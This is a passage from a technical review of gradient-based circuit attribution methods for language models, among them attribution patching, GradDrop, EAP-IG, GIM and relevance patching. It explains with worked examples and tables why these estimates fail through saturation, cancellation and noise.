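The prompts about cities and the indirect-object sentences might have been unusually easy, because the two prompts in each pair differ in only a few details. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested attribution patching on two unrelated passages, such as one about a festival and another about regulations, and found it only somewhat less effective. It also worked well on sets of prompts, including 120 pairs of indirect-object sentences.

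Kramár and colleagues define the estimated and measured effects slightly differently over a set of prompts. They average the measured effects and then take the absolute value, but they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. A node with effects of +1 and −1 on two prompts therefore has a measured effect of 0 and an estimated effect of 1, even if both estimates are exact. Taking absolute values first allows some false positives in order to reduce false negatives.

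Kramár and colleagues had already measured the nodes' effects, so they could tell when the search had found the last of the top K. Someone searching a new model can't tell, so the figures for compute used show that the ranking is efficient but not how far down the list to go.

### The same method on two robot-control models

Gradient estimates that are accurate for one model may be inaccurate for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared estimates with measured effects in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text, and replaced the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements. The metric was the error in the predicted movement.

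| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the estimates and measured effects follow a straight line. The estimates predicted both the order and the relative sizes of the effects for GR00T N1.7, but neither for π0.5.

Instructions with swapped directions caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. At several layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive while the measured effects were strongly negative. These instructions explain only part of the failure, since leaving them out raised the rank correlation only to 0.251 and the Pearson correlation to 0.097. The method also tended to underestimate effects, especially in early layers, where a change passes through more nonlinear steps before it reaches the output. Because the two models differ in many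 respects, we can't tell from this comparison which difference made the estimates fail.

The accuracy of gradient estimates also varies between language models. On indirect object identification, Zhang and Wang treat Pythia-410M as a high-error case and GPT-2 as a low-error case. Kramár and colleagues tested the same Pythia model on that task and still found attribution patching to be an efficient way to search. The two results are compatible because Zhang and Wang measured errors in the size of the five largest effects, while the computation a search needs depends on how the estimates rank the components. Errors that share a sign can leave much of a ranking intact, and Zhang and colleagues found that many components' errors on a single prompt do share a sign.

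### Edges between features of whole conversation turns

Attribution becomes harder to manage in long conversations because the number of nodes grows with the number of tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce the number of nodes by averaging the residual stream over each turn and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Each feature describes a whole turn, for instance that it contains a wrong answer to a number puzzle. They drew edges between features at four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and used gradients to estimate how much each source feature contributed to each target feature. The target feature's value before its activation function takes the place of the metric.

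To check the edges, they moved the model's state one unit along the source feature's direction at every token of that feature's turn and measured the change in the target feature. They did this for 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. They also tested features from a standard autoencoder trained on single tokens and from a hybrid of the two designs. For each conversation and design, they tested the 40 edges with the highest weights, which gave 36,000 interventions.

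The predicted and measured effects had the same sign in close to 100% of cases on average, and in at least 95% in every graph. Their sizes and ranks agreed less well. Single-token features had the highest rank correlation and hybrid features the highest Pearson correlation, while turn-averaged features did worse on both. The correlations fell for all designs as conversations became longer. Der and colleagues attribute this decline to higher-order effects, which the gradient omits and which accumulate over longer texts.

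Another reason may be that the intervention doesn't match the edge weight. For turn-averaged features, the weight is the source feature's activation times the average gradient per token along its direction. The intervention ignores the activation and applies the same push at every token. In a perfectly linear model, the measured change would therefore be the edge weight times the number of tokens in the turn, divided by the activation. If two edges both had a weight of 0.4 and a source activation of 2, but one came from a turn of 10 tokens and the other from a turn of 100, the measured changes would be 2 and 20.

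So the correlation could be well below 1 even if the gradient made no error, although the signs would still agree because activations and token counts are positive. Conversations with more turns may also vary more in turn length, which could explain part of the decline. Scaling the push to each feature's activation and averaging it over the turn in the same way as the weight would separate the effect of this mismatch from that of curvature.

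### Strong edges and all edges

Der and colleagues found the high sign agreement among edges they had already selected for high weights. Large estimates are the most likely to have the right sign, so the result doesn't extend to edges with weights near zero.

Testing only the 40 strongest edges can't reveal false negatives either. Der and colleagues' graph of one 14-turn conversation had 10.4 million edges before they removed the weaker ones. Even if every strong estimate in such a graph were correct, thousands of important edges could be ranked too low to be tested.

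The correlations are harder to interpret, because selecting a subset can lower them. Among 40 edges with similar weights, small errors can change the order. When all edges are included, separating the strong ones from the many with almost no effect also raises the correlation. In Dhawan's fly-vision network, for instance, the matched score's rank correlation was lower among the 100 classes with the largest measured effects than over all 604. A correlation over 40 selected edges therefore shouldn't be compared directly with one over a complete set.

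Testing a random sample of the low-scoring edges would give some information about false negatives. If none of 300 sampled edges had a large effect, up to about 1% of the untested ones still could, at the 95% confidence level. In a graph of 10.4 million edges, that is about 100,000.

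## Why can an important component have a gradient near zero?

Kramár and colleagues attribute many of the false negatives among Pythia-12B's keys and queries to saturation, where small changes around a component's current value barely affect the model's output but fully replacing that value has a large effect.

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is a simple example of this problem. It rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, and its slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The slope is 0.25 at x = 0, but only 0.105 at x = −2 and 0.0025 at x = 6.

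| Change in x | Measured change in σ | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 |
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 |

For the move from 6 to −2, the estimate is about 45 times too small. Adding the quadratic term brings it to −0.098, which is still nine times too small, because the curve's slope and curvature are both near zero at 6.

For the reverse move, the estimate is within 5% of the measured change, partly by luck. Between −2 and 6 the slope rises to 0.25 and then falls almost to zero, and its average over the path, 0.110, happens to be close to its value at −2. So taking the gradient at the other end does not always fix the estimate. Between 6 and −6, for example, the slope is near zero at both ends. In a whole network, the gradient from the other prompt's run also estimates the effect of a different intervention, because all the other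 components have that prompt's values too.

### Attention when one key changes

An attention head multiplies the current position's query by each position's key to get a *score* for that position. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Let sⱼ be the score of position j and pⱼ its weight. If only the key at position j changes, the other scores stay fixed, and so does the sum of their exponentials, R. The weight is then

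pⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(sⱼ) + R) = σ(sⱼ − log R).

So the weight follows the sigmoid curve. Suppose a head gives one position 99.8% of its attention on the clean prompt, and swapping in the key from the corrupted prompt would lower that position's score by 8. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, as in the table's first row, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.020.

The effect on the metric also depends on what the head reads at each position. Let gₖ be the rate at which M changes with the weight pₖ. By the chain rule, the gradient of M with respect to the score sⱼ is

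pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(gⱼ − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average of g over the other positions, weighted by their attention weights. The product pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is the slope of the sigmoid. When a head attends almost entirely to one position, this product is close to zero, and the gradient is tiny however much the metric depends on that position.

### Recomputing the attention weights

The *query-key fix* of Kramár and colleagues computes the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to the rest of the model. To estimate the effect of replacing a query, they combine the query from the corrupted prompt with the keys from the clean prompt. This gives new weights p̃ₖ, and the estimate is

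Σₖ (p̃ₖ − pₖ) × ∂M/∂pₖ,

with the gradient from the clean run. For a key, they add up this expression over all the queries that read it. If the metric rises by 2 per unit of attention to position j and doesn't depend on the other positions, ordinary attribution patching gives −0.039 for the change in the example above, while the corrected estimate is −1.757. That is exact if the rest of the model is linear.

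Recomputing the weights for every query takes about as much computation as the attention step of one forward pass. For keys, recomputing every weight separately would take computation proportional to T³ on a prompt of T tokens, because each head has T keys, up to T queries attend to each key, and each query has up to T weights. This can be reduced to T² because changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions. If the weights are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the first falls to 0.20, the others rise to 0.48 and 0.32, so one number per query-key pair determines all the new weights. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

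The query-key fix removed many of the false negatives among Pythia-12B's attention nodes on the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. For many of the keys and queries that ordinary attribution patching had missed, replacement changed the attention weights a lot, as expected if saturation was the cause. Kramár and colleagues also tested GradDrop, which targets effects that cancel each other out, but most of the improvement on these prompts came from the query-key fix. They recommend using that fix alone for attention nodes over a set of prompts.

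The fix corrects the estimates only for the queries and keys themselves. An earlier component that acts through a later head's keys can still be a false negative, because its gradient passes through the flat part of the softmax. The fix also doesn't correct for any curvature after the attention weights.

### Averaging the gradient over the path

A more general approach is to replace the slope at the start with the average slope over the whole displacement. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this idea as *integrated gradients* in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs. They compare an input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and move along the straight line between them. The attribution for input i is

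(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where F is the network's output. The attributions for all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. If x and x′ differ in only one input, that input's attribution must therefore equal the whole change in the output.

The same argument applies to one component inside a network. Let a be its value, d its displacement and g(t) = M(a + td), with everything else fixed except what lies downstream. Then

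∫₀¹ ∇M(a + td) · d dt = ∫₀¹ g′(t) dt = g(1) − g(0) = M(a + d) − M(a),

which is the measured effect. The result is exact for any displacement and any amount of curvature.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of gradients. For the sigmoid between 6 and −2, dividing the path into five equal parts and using the gradient at the middle of each gives −0.887, about 1% from the correct −0.878. Using the gradient at the end of each part nearer to 6 gives −0.779, which is 11% too small but much closer than the −0.020 estimated from the gradient at 6 alone.

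However, integrating gradients along the path makes little sense for estimating one component's effect. Each gradient needs a forward and a backward pass with only that component moved, while a single forward pass with the component fully replaced measures the effect directly. Zhang and Wang calculate that integrating separately for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, with ten steps per head, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt.

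In their results for the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the average error for the five heads with the largest effects rose from 17.3% of the range of measured effects with 10 steps to 18.5% with 35. More steps should bring the sum closer to the integral, which equals the measured effect. The remaining error therefore presumably has a source other than the number of steps, such as a mismatch between the path and the replacement that produced the measured effects.

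### Moving the whole input at once

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid a separate path for every component by moving them all together. Their method, *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts and runs the model on several blends. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

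(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (average gradient of M with respect to the input of v),

where the average runs over m blends. The blends are evenly spaced between the two prompts and include the clean prompt but not the corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. One set of runs serves all edges, so in theory the method takes m times as long as ordinary edge attribution patching. In a timing test by Zhang and Wang on GPT-2, it took 4.9 seconds against 1.6.

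The blends also make the KL divergence usable as the metric, because its gradient is zero on the clean prompt but generally not on the blends.

The proof for a single component doesn't apply to EAP-IG, because it requires all other components to keep their clean values unless they are downstream of that component. In the earlier example, A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If both fall evenly as the input moves from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, the gradient of the metric A × B with respect to A, which is B, falls from 1 to 0 and averages one half. The table gives the effect of replacing only A's value in the clean run with its corrupted value. The averaged gradient is computed with many steps.

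| Metric | Measured effect | Gradient on the clean prompt | Gradient averaged over blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A × B | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A + B − A × B | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In both rows, the ordinary estimate is exact and the averaged one is wrong. For either metric, the averaged gradient splits the total change of −1 equally between A and B. This is a sensible way to divide a joint effect, but it doesn't predict what happens when only A or only B changes.

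EAP-IG can also be inexact when only one component matters, because moving the input in a straight line doesn't move the component's output in a straight line. Suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a component outputs u = x², and the metric is M = u². Both u and M rise from 0 to 1. The gradient of M with respect to u is 2u = 2x², which averages 2/3 over the blends, so the estimate is 2/3 instead of 1. Interpolating the component outputs directly would remove this error. Marks and colleagues' method does this, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG but took longer, because the computation it needs grows with the number of layers.

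### Circuits from averaged gradients

Hanna and colleagues tested their method on circuits. They call a circuit *faithful* if the model still does the task when all edges outside the circuit carry values from the corrupted prompt. They score faithfulness as the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the circuit recovers. If the model's metric is −0.5 on corrupted prompts and 3.5 on clean ones, a circuit that reaches 2.9 scores 0.85. They looked for circuits that scored at least 0.85 and contained 1–2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

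They used six tasks, including indirect object identification, naming the country of a given capital, and subject-verb agreement. The EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from ordinary edge attribution patching on every task and clearly more faithful on several. The method is now a common choice. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, for example, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use EAP-IG with five steps to choose which modules to adapt when changing a fact a language model has learned. They cite gradient saturation as their reason for using it.

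A straight line between the two prompts can also run mostly through flat regions, and five steps may miss the short stretch where the metric changes. *EAP-GP* (2025) still averages gradients but uses a different path to try to avoid saturation. The paper compares the faithfulness of circuits found by ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and EAP-GP at several circuit sizes. The table shows a small and a larger circuit for three of the tasks.

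| Task | Edges removed | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 98.79% | 64.7% | 69.7% | 68.6% |
| Indirect object | 96.79% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 99.2% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 96.2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 97.2% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Country and capital | 99.2% | 44.0% | 74.9% | 83.5% |
| Country and capital | 96.8% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% |

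Averaging helped most on the country task, where EAP-IG improved the smallest circuit by 31 percentage points and EAP-GP's new path added another 8.5. The differences were much smaller on the other two tasks in the table. On the indirect-object task, EAP-GP beat EAP-IG at five of seven circuit sizes, and ordinary edge attribution patching beat EAP-IG at two sizes. On subject–verb agreement, EAP-GP was ahead only for the three smallest circuits. On another task, the new path helped more than averaging did. With 99.2% of the edges removed, faithfulness was 55.2% for ordinary edge attribution patching, 60.5% for EAP-IG and 74.7% for EAP-GP.

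When one component moves alone, the path doesn't matter because the integral depends only on the metric at the two ends. When several components move, the path determines how they share the total change. For example, if the metric is A × B and both components go from 1 to 0, moving A first gives A the entire change of −1 and B nothing, while moving B first does the opposite. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that general principles single out the straight line, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that integrated gradients is unique under other sets of axioms. These results justify one way of dividing a joint change, but a component's share still needn't equal its effect when it changes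 alone.

### Attention that compensates for a changed score

The gradient of an attention score can also vanish without saturation. The formula pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(gⱼ − ḡ) is zero when gⱼ equals ḡ, which happens when the head could read the same information at the other positions it attends to. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this *attention self-repair*. In their example, a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions with the value 1, and no weight to a third position with the value 0. Lowering the score of one of the first two positions moves attention to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both scores are lowered.

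With finite scores, the effect is slightly less extreme. If the scores are 3, 3 and 0, the head's output is 0.976. Lowering one of the high scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.021, while lowering both to 0 reduces it by 0.309.

Here, the small gradient matches the small measured effect of changing a single score. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, as in the query-key fix, would also show a small effect. Edin and colleagues instead want to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules in the backward pass.

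The new rule for attention divides the scores by a *temperature* greater than 1 before computing the softmax gradient, which makes the weights more equal. With a temperature of 3, the third position's weight in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.16, so its different value affects the gradient more. Edin and colleagues chose this rule by experiment rather than deriving it, looking for a good match to the effects of removing several scores at once.

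GIM also treats the divisor in normalisation layers as a constant. When a component is removed, the residual stream's norm usually shrinks, so normalisation amplifies the other components' contributions. Ordinary gradients include this compensation, which GIM leaves out.

GIM's remaining rule halves the gradient through a product whose factors both depend on the same quantity. Suppose a query is 4X and a key is 5X, so their product is 20X². At X = 3 the product is 180, and setting X to zero removes all of it. The gradient is 120, which gives an estimate of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual change. Halving the gradient makes the estimate exact for replacement with zero, but not for other replacements. If X changes from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100. The ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved one is 60, so the correction doubles the error from 20 to 40. Activation patching usually makes nonzero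 replacements like this one, because it uses values from a second prompt.

Edin and colleagues used the modified gradients in edge attribution patching and tested the resulting circuits on MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The tests covered indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. They report the best results so far on the benchmark's circuit-localization track. They also found that constant normalisation and divided products worked considerably better together than either did alone.

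### Better circuits from less accurate estimates

Such results don't show that a method estimates the effects of single components more accurately. In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, GIM had larger errors than ordinary attribution patching when estimating the effects of single attention heads on 12 of 13 tasks, although it had smaller errors in a separate test on Pythia-410M.

A less accurate score can produce a better circuit because the faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once. For the metric A + B − A × B, corrupting A or B alone has no effect, so a ranking by measured effects puts both at the bottom. If the circuit leaves both out, the test corrupts both and the metric falls from 1 to 0. The averaged gradient wrongly predicts an effect of −0.5 for corrupting each one alone, and that error keeps them in the circuit.

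Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from the measured effect of each edge, which edge attribution patching approximates. These circuits were more faithful than the gradient-based ones on only some tasks, so removing all approximation error from the single-edge scores didn't reliably give the best circuit. Part of the reason may be that they assembled circuits from separately scored edges, which they note could be less accurate than a step-by-step search such as ACDC.

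Methods that each find useful circuits can disagree about individual components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with *relevance patching*, which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. Across six tasks and five models, the two methods' component scores on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. If both rankings had a correlation of 0.9 with the measured effects, they would correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, so on a typical example at least one method must fall well short of 0.9. The circuits the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Yet for five of the six tasks, removing the task's circuit reduced accuracy clearly more than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition.

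## Why do gradient estimates fail when effects cancel or gradients are noisy?

A gradient can be close to zero even when no function between the component and the output is flat. A component usually influences the output by several routes, and if some raise the metric while others lower it, their contributions to the gradient can almost cancel.

In a transformer, the *direct effect* of replacing a component's output is the change in the metric when all later heads and MLPs keep their old outputs, so only the residual stream carries the new value forward. The *indirect effect* is the rest of the change, which occurs because the new value changes the outputs of later components. Activation patching measures the sum of the two.

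Suppose a replacement has a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4.8, so the measured effect is 0.2. If the gradient gets the direct effect exactly right but overstates the indirect effect by 4%, the indirect part becomes −4.992 and the estimate is 0.008, which is 25 times too small. The indirect effect is 24 times as large as the measured effect, so a 4% error in it, which would normally be good for a first-order estimate, is 96% of the measured effect. If the gradient understated the indirect effect by 4% instead, the estimate would be 0.392, almost twice the measured effect.

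### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop to find components that ordinary attribution patching misses for this reason. It runs one backward pass for each of the model's L layers. In the pass for a given layer, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which has the same effect as holding the output at its clean value. Each pass gives every component a new estimate, and the final score is

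(1 / (L − 1)) × (sum over layers of |estimate with that layer dropped|).

The divisor is L − 1 because one of the L estimates is always zero, the one that drops the component's own layer.

Suppose the component in the example is in layer 3 of a ten-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 7.

| Dropped layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 |
| each of the other eight | 0.008 |

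The absolute values add up to 5.064, so the score is 0.56 and the component is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

However, the score doesn't estimate the original intervention. The measured effect is 0.2, while the score is 0.56 in the ten-layer model and would be 0.15 in a 36-layer model with the same two routes. Each pass estimates the effect of a real intervention, in which the component changes while one layer's output stays fixed, but the average of the absolute values doesn't correspond to any single intervention and has no sign. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the measured effect would be zero, but the score in the ten-layer model would still be 0.56. In a search that tests the top candidates, checking this false positive takes one forward pass, but reporting the score as an effect size would be misleading.

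GradDrop rarely creates new false negatives, because most components' effects depend on only a few later layers. If five later layers matter in a 36-layer model, at least 30 of the passes return the ordinary estimate, so the score is at least 30/35 of that estimate's absolute value. But GradDrop can't distinguish between routes that pass through the same layer. If two heads in layer 7 contributed +5 and −4.992 and there were no other routes, dropping layer 7 would remove both contributions, and every other pass would leave their sum at 0.008.

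Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation caused the false negatives by dividing the size of each node's direct effect by the size of its total effect. This ratio is 25 in the example above. For three of the worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for nodes that have a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. These neurons show that the problem occurs, but three are too few to estimate how common it is.

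The extra computation is L backward passes, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. This is small compared with testing millions of neurons, but noticeable when the ordinary estimates already rank the important nodes near the top. Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out for edges because edge scores already separate the routes, so the +5 and the −4.8 would appear as two large scores on different edges.

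### Effects that cancel across prompts

A component can also raise the metric on one prompt and lower it on another. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a *cancellation ratio*,

1 − |sum of effects| / (sum of |effects|),

which is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of +1.0 and −0.8 on two prompts, the ratio is 1 − 0.2/1.8 = 0.89. They found that such cancellation was frequent across their indirect-object prompts.

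The average effect in this example is 0.1. Estimates of +0.9 and −0.9 would be within 13% of the measured effects, yet their average is zero. Averaging absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do, prevents this false negative, but the result, 0.9, estimates the typical size of the effect on a single prompt. Researchers need the signed average to learn whether a component consistently favours the correct answer, and the average of absolute values to find components that matter on individual prompts. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how many false negatives their choice prevents.

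Taking absolute values can't undo the cancellation of direct and indirect effects on a single prompt, because the backward pass has already added them together. Using more prompts often helps, because effects that almost cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another, where the component then gets a larger score. This may be why GradDrop helped less over sets of prompts, where Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

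A component that matters on very few prompts has a small average effect, with or without absolute values. For example, an effect of 3 on one of 120 prompts and zero on the rest averages 0.025. Kramár and colleagues found a few such components, which responded only to one particular name.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient is also a poor guide if it changes a lot over distances much shorter than the displacement. Take

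M(a) = a + 0.1 sin(50a).

Suppose M = a + 0.1 sin(50a). The sine term adds or subtracts at most 0.1, but it dominates the slope, which is 1 + 5cos(50a). Raising a by 1 from a = 0 increases M by 0.97, while the first-order estimate is 6. Starting from a = 0.063, the same step increases M by 1.03, but the estimate is −4.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the gradients of ReLU networks with random weights at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network had one input, one output and 200 units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

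The reason is that a unit's gradient is a sum over all paths from that unit to the output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Suppose each of two inputs switches on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. With N units per layer and random weights of variance 2/N, each layer multiplies the expected squared gradient by

N × 1/2 × 2/N = 1,

but multiplies the expected product of the two inputs' gradients by

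N × 1/4 × 2/N = 1/2.

After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline. With skip connections alone, the correlation in a network of L layers is (3/4)^L, or 0.056 for ten layers. If the network also normalises its activations and scales down what each layer adds, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a 100-layer network in which each layer's contribution is scaled by 0.1, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7.

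The theory of shattered gradients only weakly supports the common claim that shattering explains errors in language models. Skip connections reduce shattering, and the residual stream is a series of them. The analysis also covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. In four trained language models, Guo and colleagues found that the effects of small steps along learned features matched the gradient's predictions almost exactly, so the gradient can't have fluctuated much over those distances in those directions.

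### Averaging over noise

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence that gradients fluctuate in trained image classifiers. As the input moved gradually from a picture to a slightly noisy copy that looked the same to a person, the classifier kept giving the right answer, but the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's colours changed substantially.

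Their remedy is to add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

(1/n) × (sum of ∇M(x + noise) over n noisy copies).

The noise has to be wide enough to cover the fluctuations. In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost completely removes the ripple, and the average slope is 1.00. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the average slope at a = 0 is still 5.4, because the noise covers only a small part of one ripple. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little change beyond 50 samples, which require 50 forward and backward passes.

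The average estimates the gradient of a smoothed metric, obtained by averaging M over noisy inputs. This smoothed gradient may predict a finite change better than the original gradient, but unlike integrated gradients, it doesn't follow the path to the replacement value, so it does little to correct for saturation. For the sigmoid function at x = 6, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average slope only from 0.0025 to 0.0040. The estimated change for a move to −2 is therefore −0.03, while the measured change is −0.878.

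Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, mainly by whether the highlighted pixels lay on the object, and did not compare the scores with measured effects. They concede that the maps may look sharper for other reasons, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Averaging also does not fix other faults in the underlying score. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* points out that if a constant shift of the inputs changes a saliency map, it also changes the averaged map.

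### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass instead of averaging many gradients. Its method, relevance patching, multiplies each activation's displacement by a number, as attribution patching does, and needs no more passes. But it replaces the derivatives of some operations with rules from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides a model's output score among the activations in each layer so that each layer's shares add up to the same total.

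*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes this as taking the gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but a different backward pass. The rules determine how the scores differ from ordinary gradients.

For normalisation, the rule treats the divisor as a constant, as Edin and colleagues' method does. In the earlier example, replacing the state (1, 0) with (0, 1) had a measured effect of 2, but the gradient estimate was 1. With a fixed divisor, the gradient is (−1, 1) and the estimate is 2, which matches the measured effect because both states have the same length. But if the replacement is (2, 0), normalisation cancels the change, so the measured effect is 0. The ordinary gradient correctly gives 0, while the fixed divisor gives −1. In a similar simplified model, Kramár and colleagues found that fixing the divisor mostly increases the error when the two states are close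 together.

For activation functions, the rule replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For example, the smooth activation function SiLU multiplies x by σ(x). At x = 1, its slope is 0.928 and its output is 0.731, so the rule uses 0.731 instead of 0.928.

| Change in input | Measured change in output | Estimate from slope | Estimate from ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | −0.731 | −0.928 | −0.731 |
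| 1 to 2 | 1.031 | 0.928 | 0.731 |

The ratio is exact when the input is set to zero, but it is less accurate than the slope for the second change, which is more typical of activation patching. So the theory behind the rule doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

The available rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance passes backwards only through the values. Queries and keys affect the output only through those weights, so they would all score zero under this rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the rule, but in their experiments they used ordinary derivatives for the backward pass through attention.

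For models whose MLPs multiply two activations, they also halved the signal through the product, as Edin and colleagues do. They left the gradients of ordinary linear layers unchanged.

### How well relevance patching agrees with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For five of the models, the table gives Pearson correlations with the measured effects, listing attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

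| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. The improvement was often largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 small, much of the MLP improvement probably comes from the first MLP. Nanda had found gradient estimates to be bad only for that MLP, and a single large outlier can ruin a Pearson correlation.

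The results were much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test, so the method's success on smaller models may not carry over to larger ones. A correlation also can't show whether the estimates have the right overall scale.

The experiments applied the rules together, so the correlations don't show which rule helped. The normalisation rule may not explain much of the gain in the residual stream, since attribution patching became no more accurate when Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2. The rule for activation functions may matter more, but testing this would require applying the rules one at a time.

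Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also searched Pythia-70M for subject–verb agreement circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. The circuits from relevance patching were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, which needs several times as many passes.

### Choosing neurons to steer a model

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used a modified gradient of this kind to decide where to intervene. They wanted a model to perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without seeing any examples of it in the prompt. Their "neurons" are single entries in the outputs of attention heads. Each neuron's score was its average difference in activation between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none, multiplied by the modified gradient of the correct answer's logit. They then added the activation difference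 to the neurons with the highest scores at the last token.

Even some of the highest-ranked neurons had estimates with the wrong sign. On the translation task in Llama 3.2 3B, Ernst and colleagues tested individual neurons from the 16 with the highest scores. All had large positive estimates, but some lowered the logit of the correct word.

The next table shows the average accuracy after changing 64 neurons. The answer is a word in the prompt for extractive tasks but not for abstractive ones. The last column adds a search that repeatedly recalculates the gradient with the current changes in place and adjusts which neurons are changed and by how much.

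| Model and tasks | Ordinary gradient | Modified gradient | Modified gradient and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, abstractive | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2, extractive | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3, abstractive | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3, extractive | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3, abstractive | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3, extractive | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

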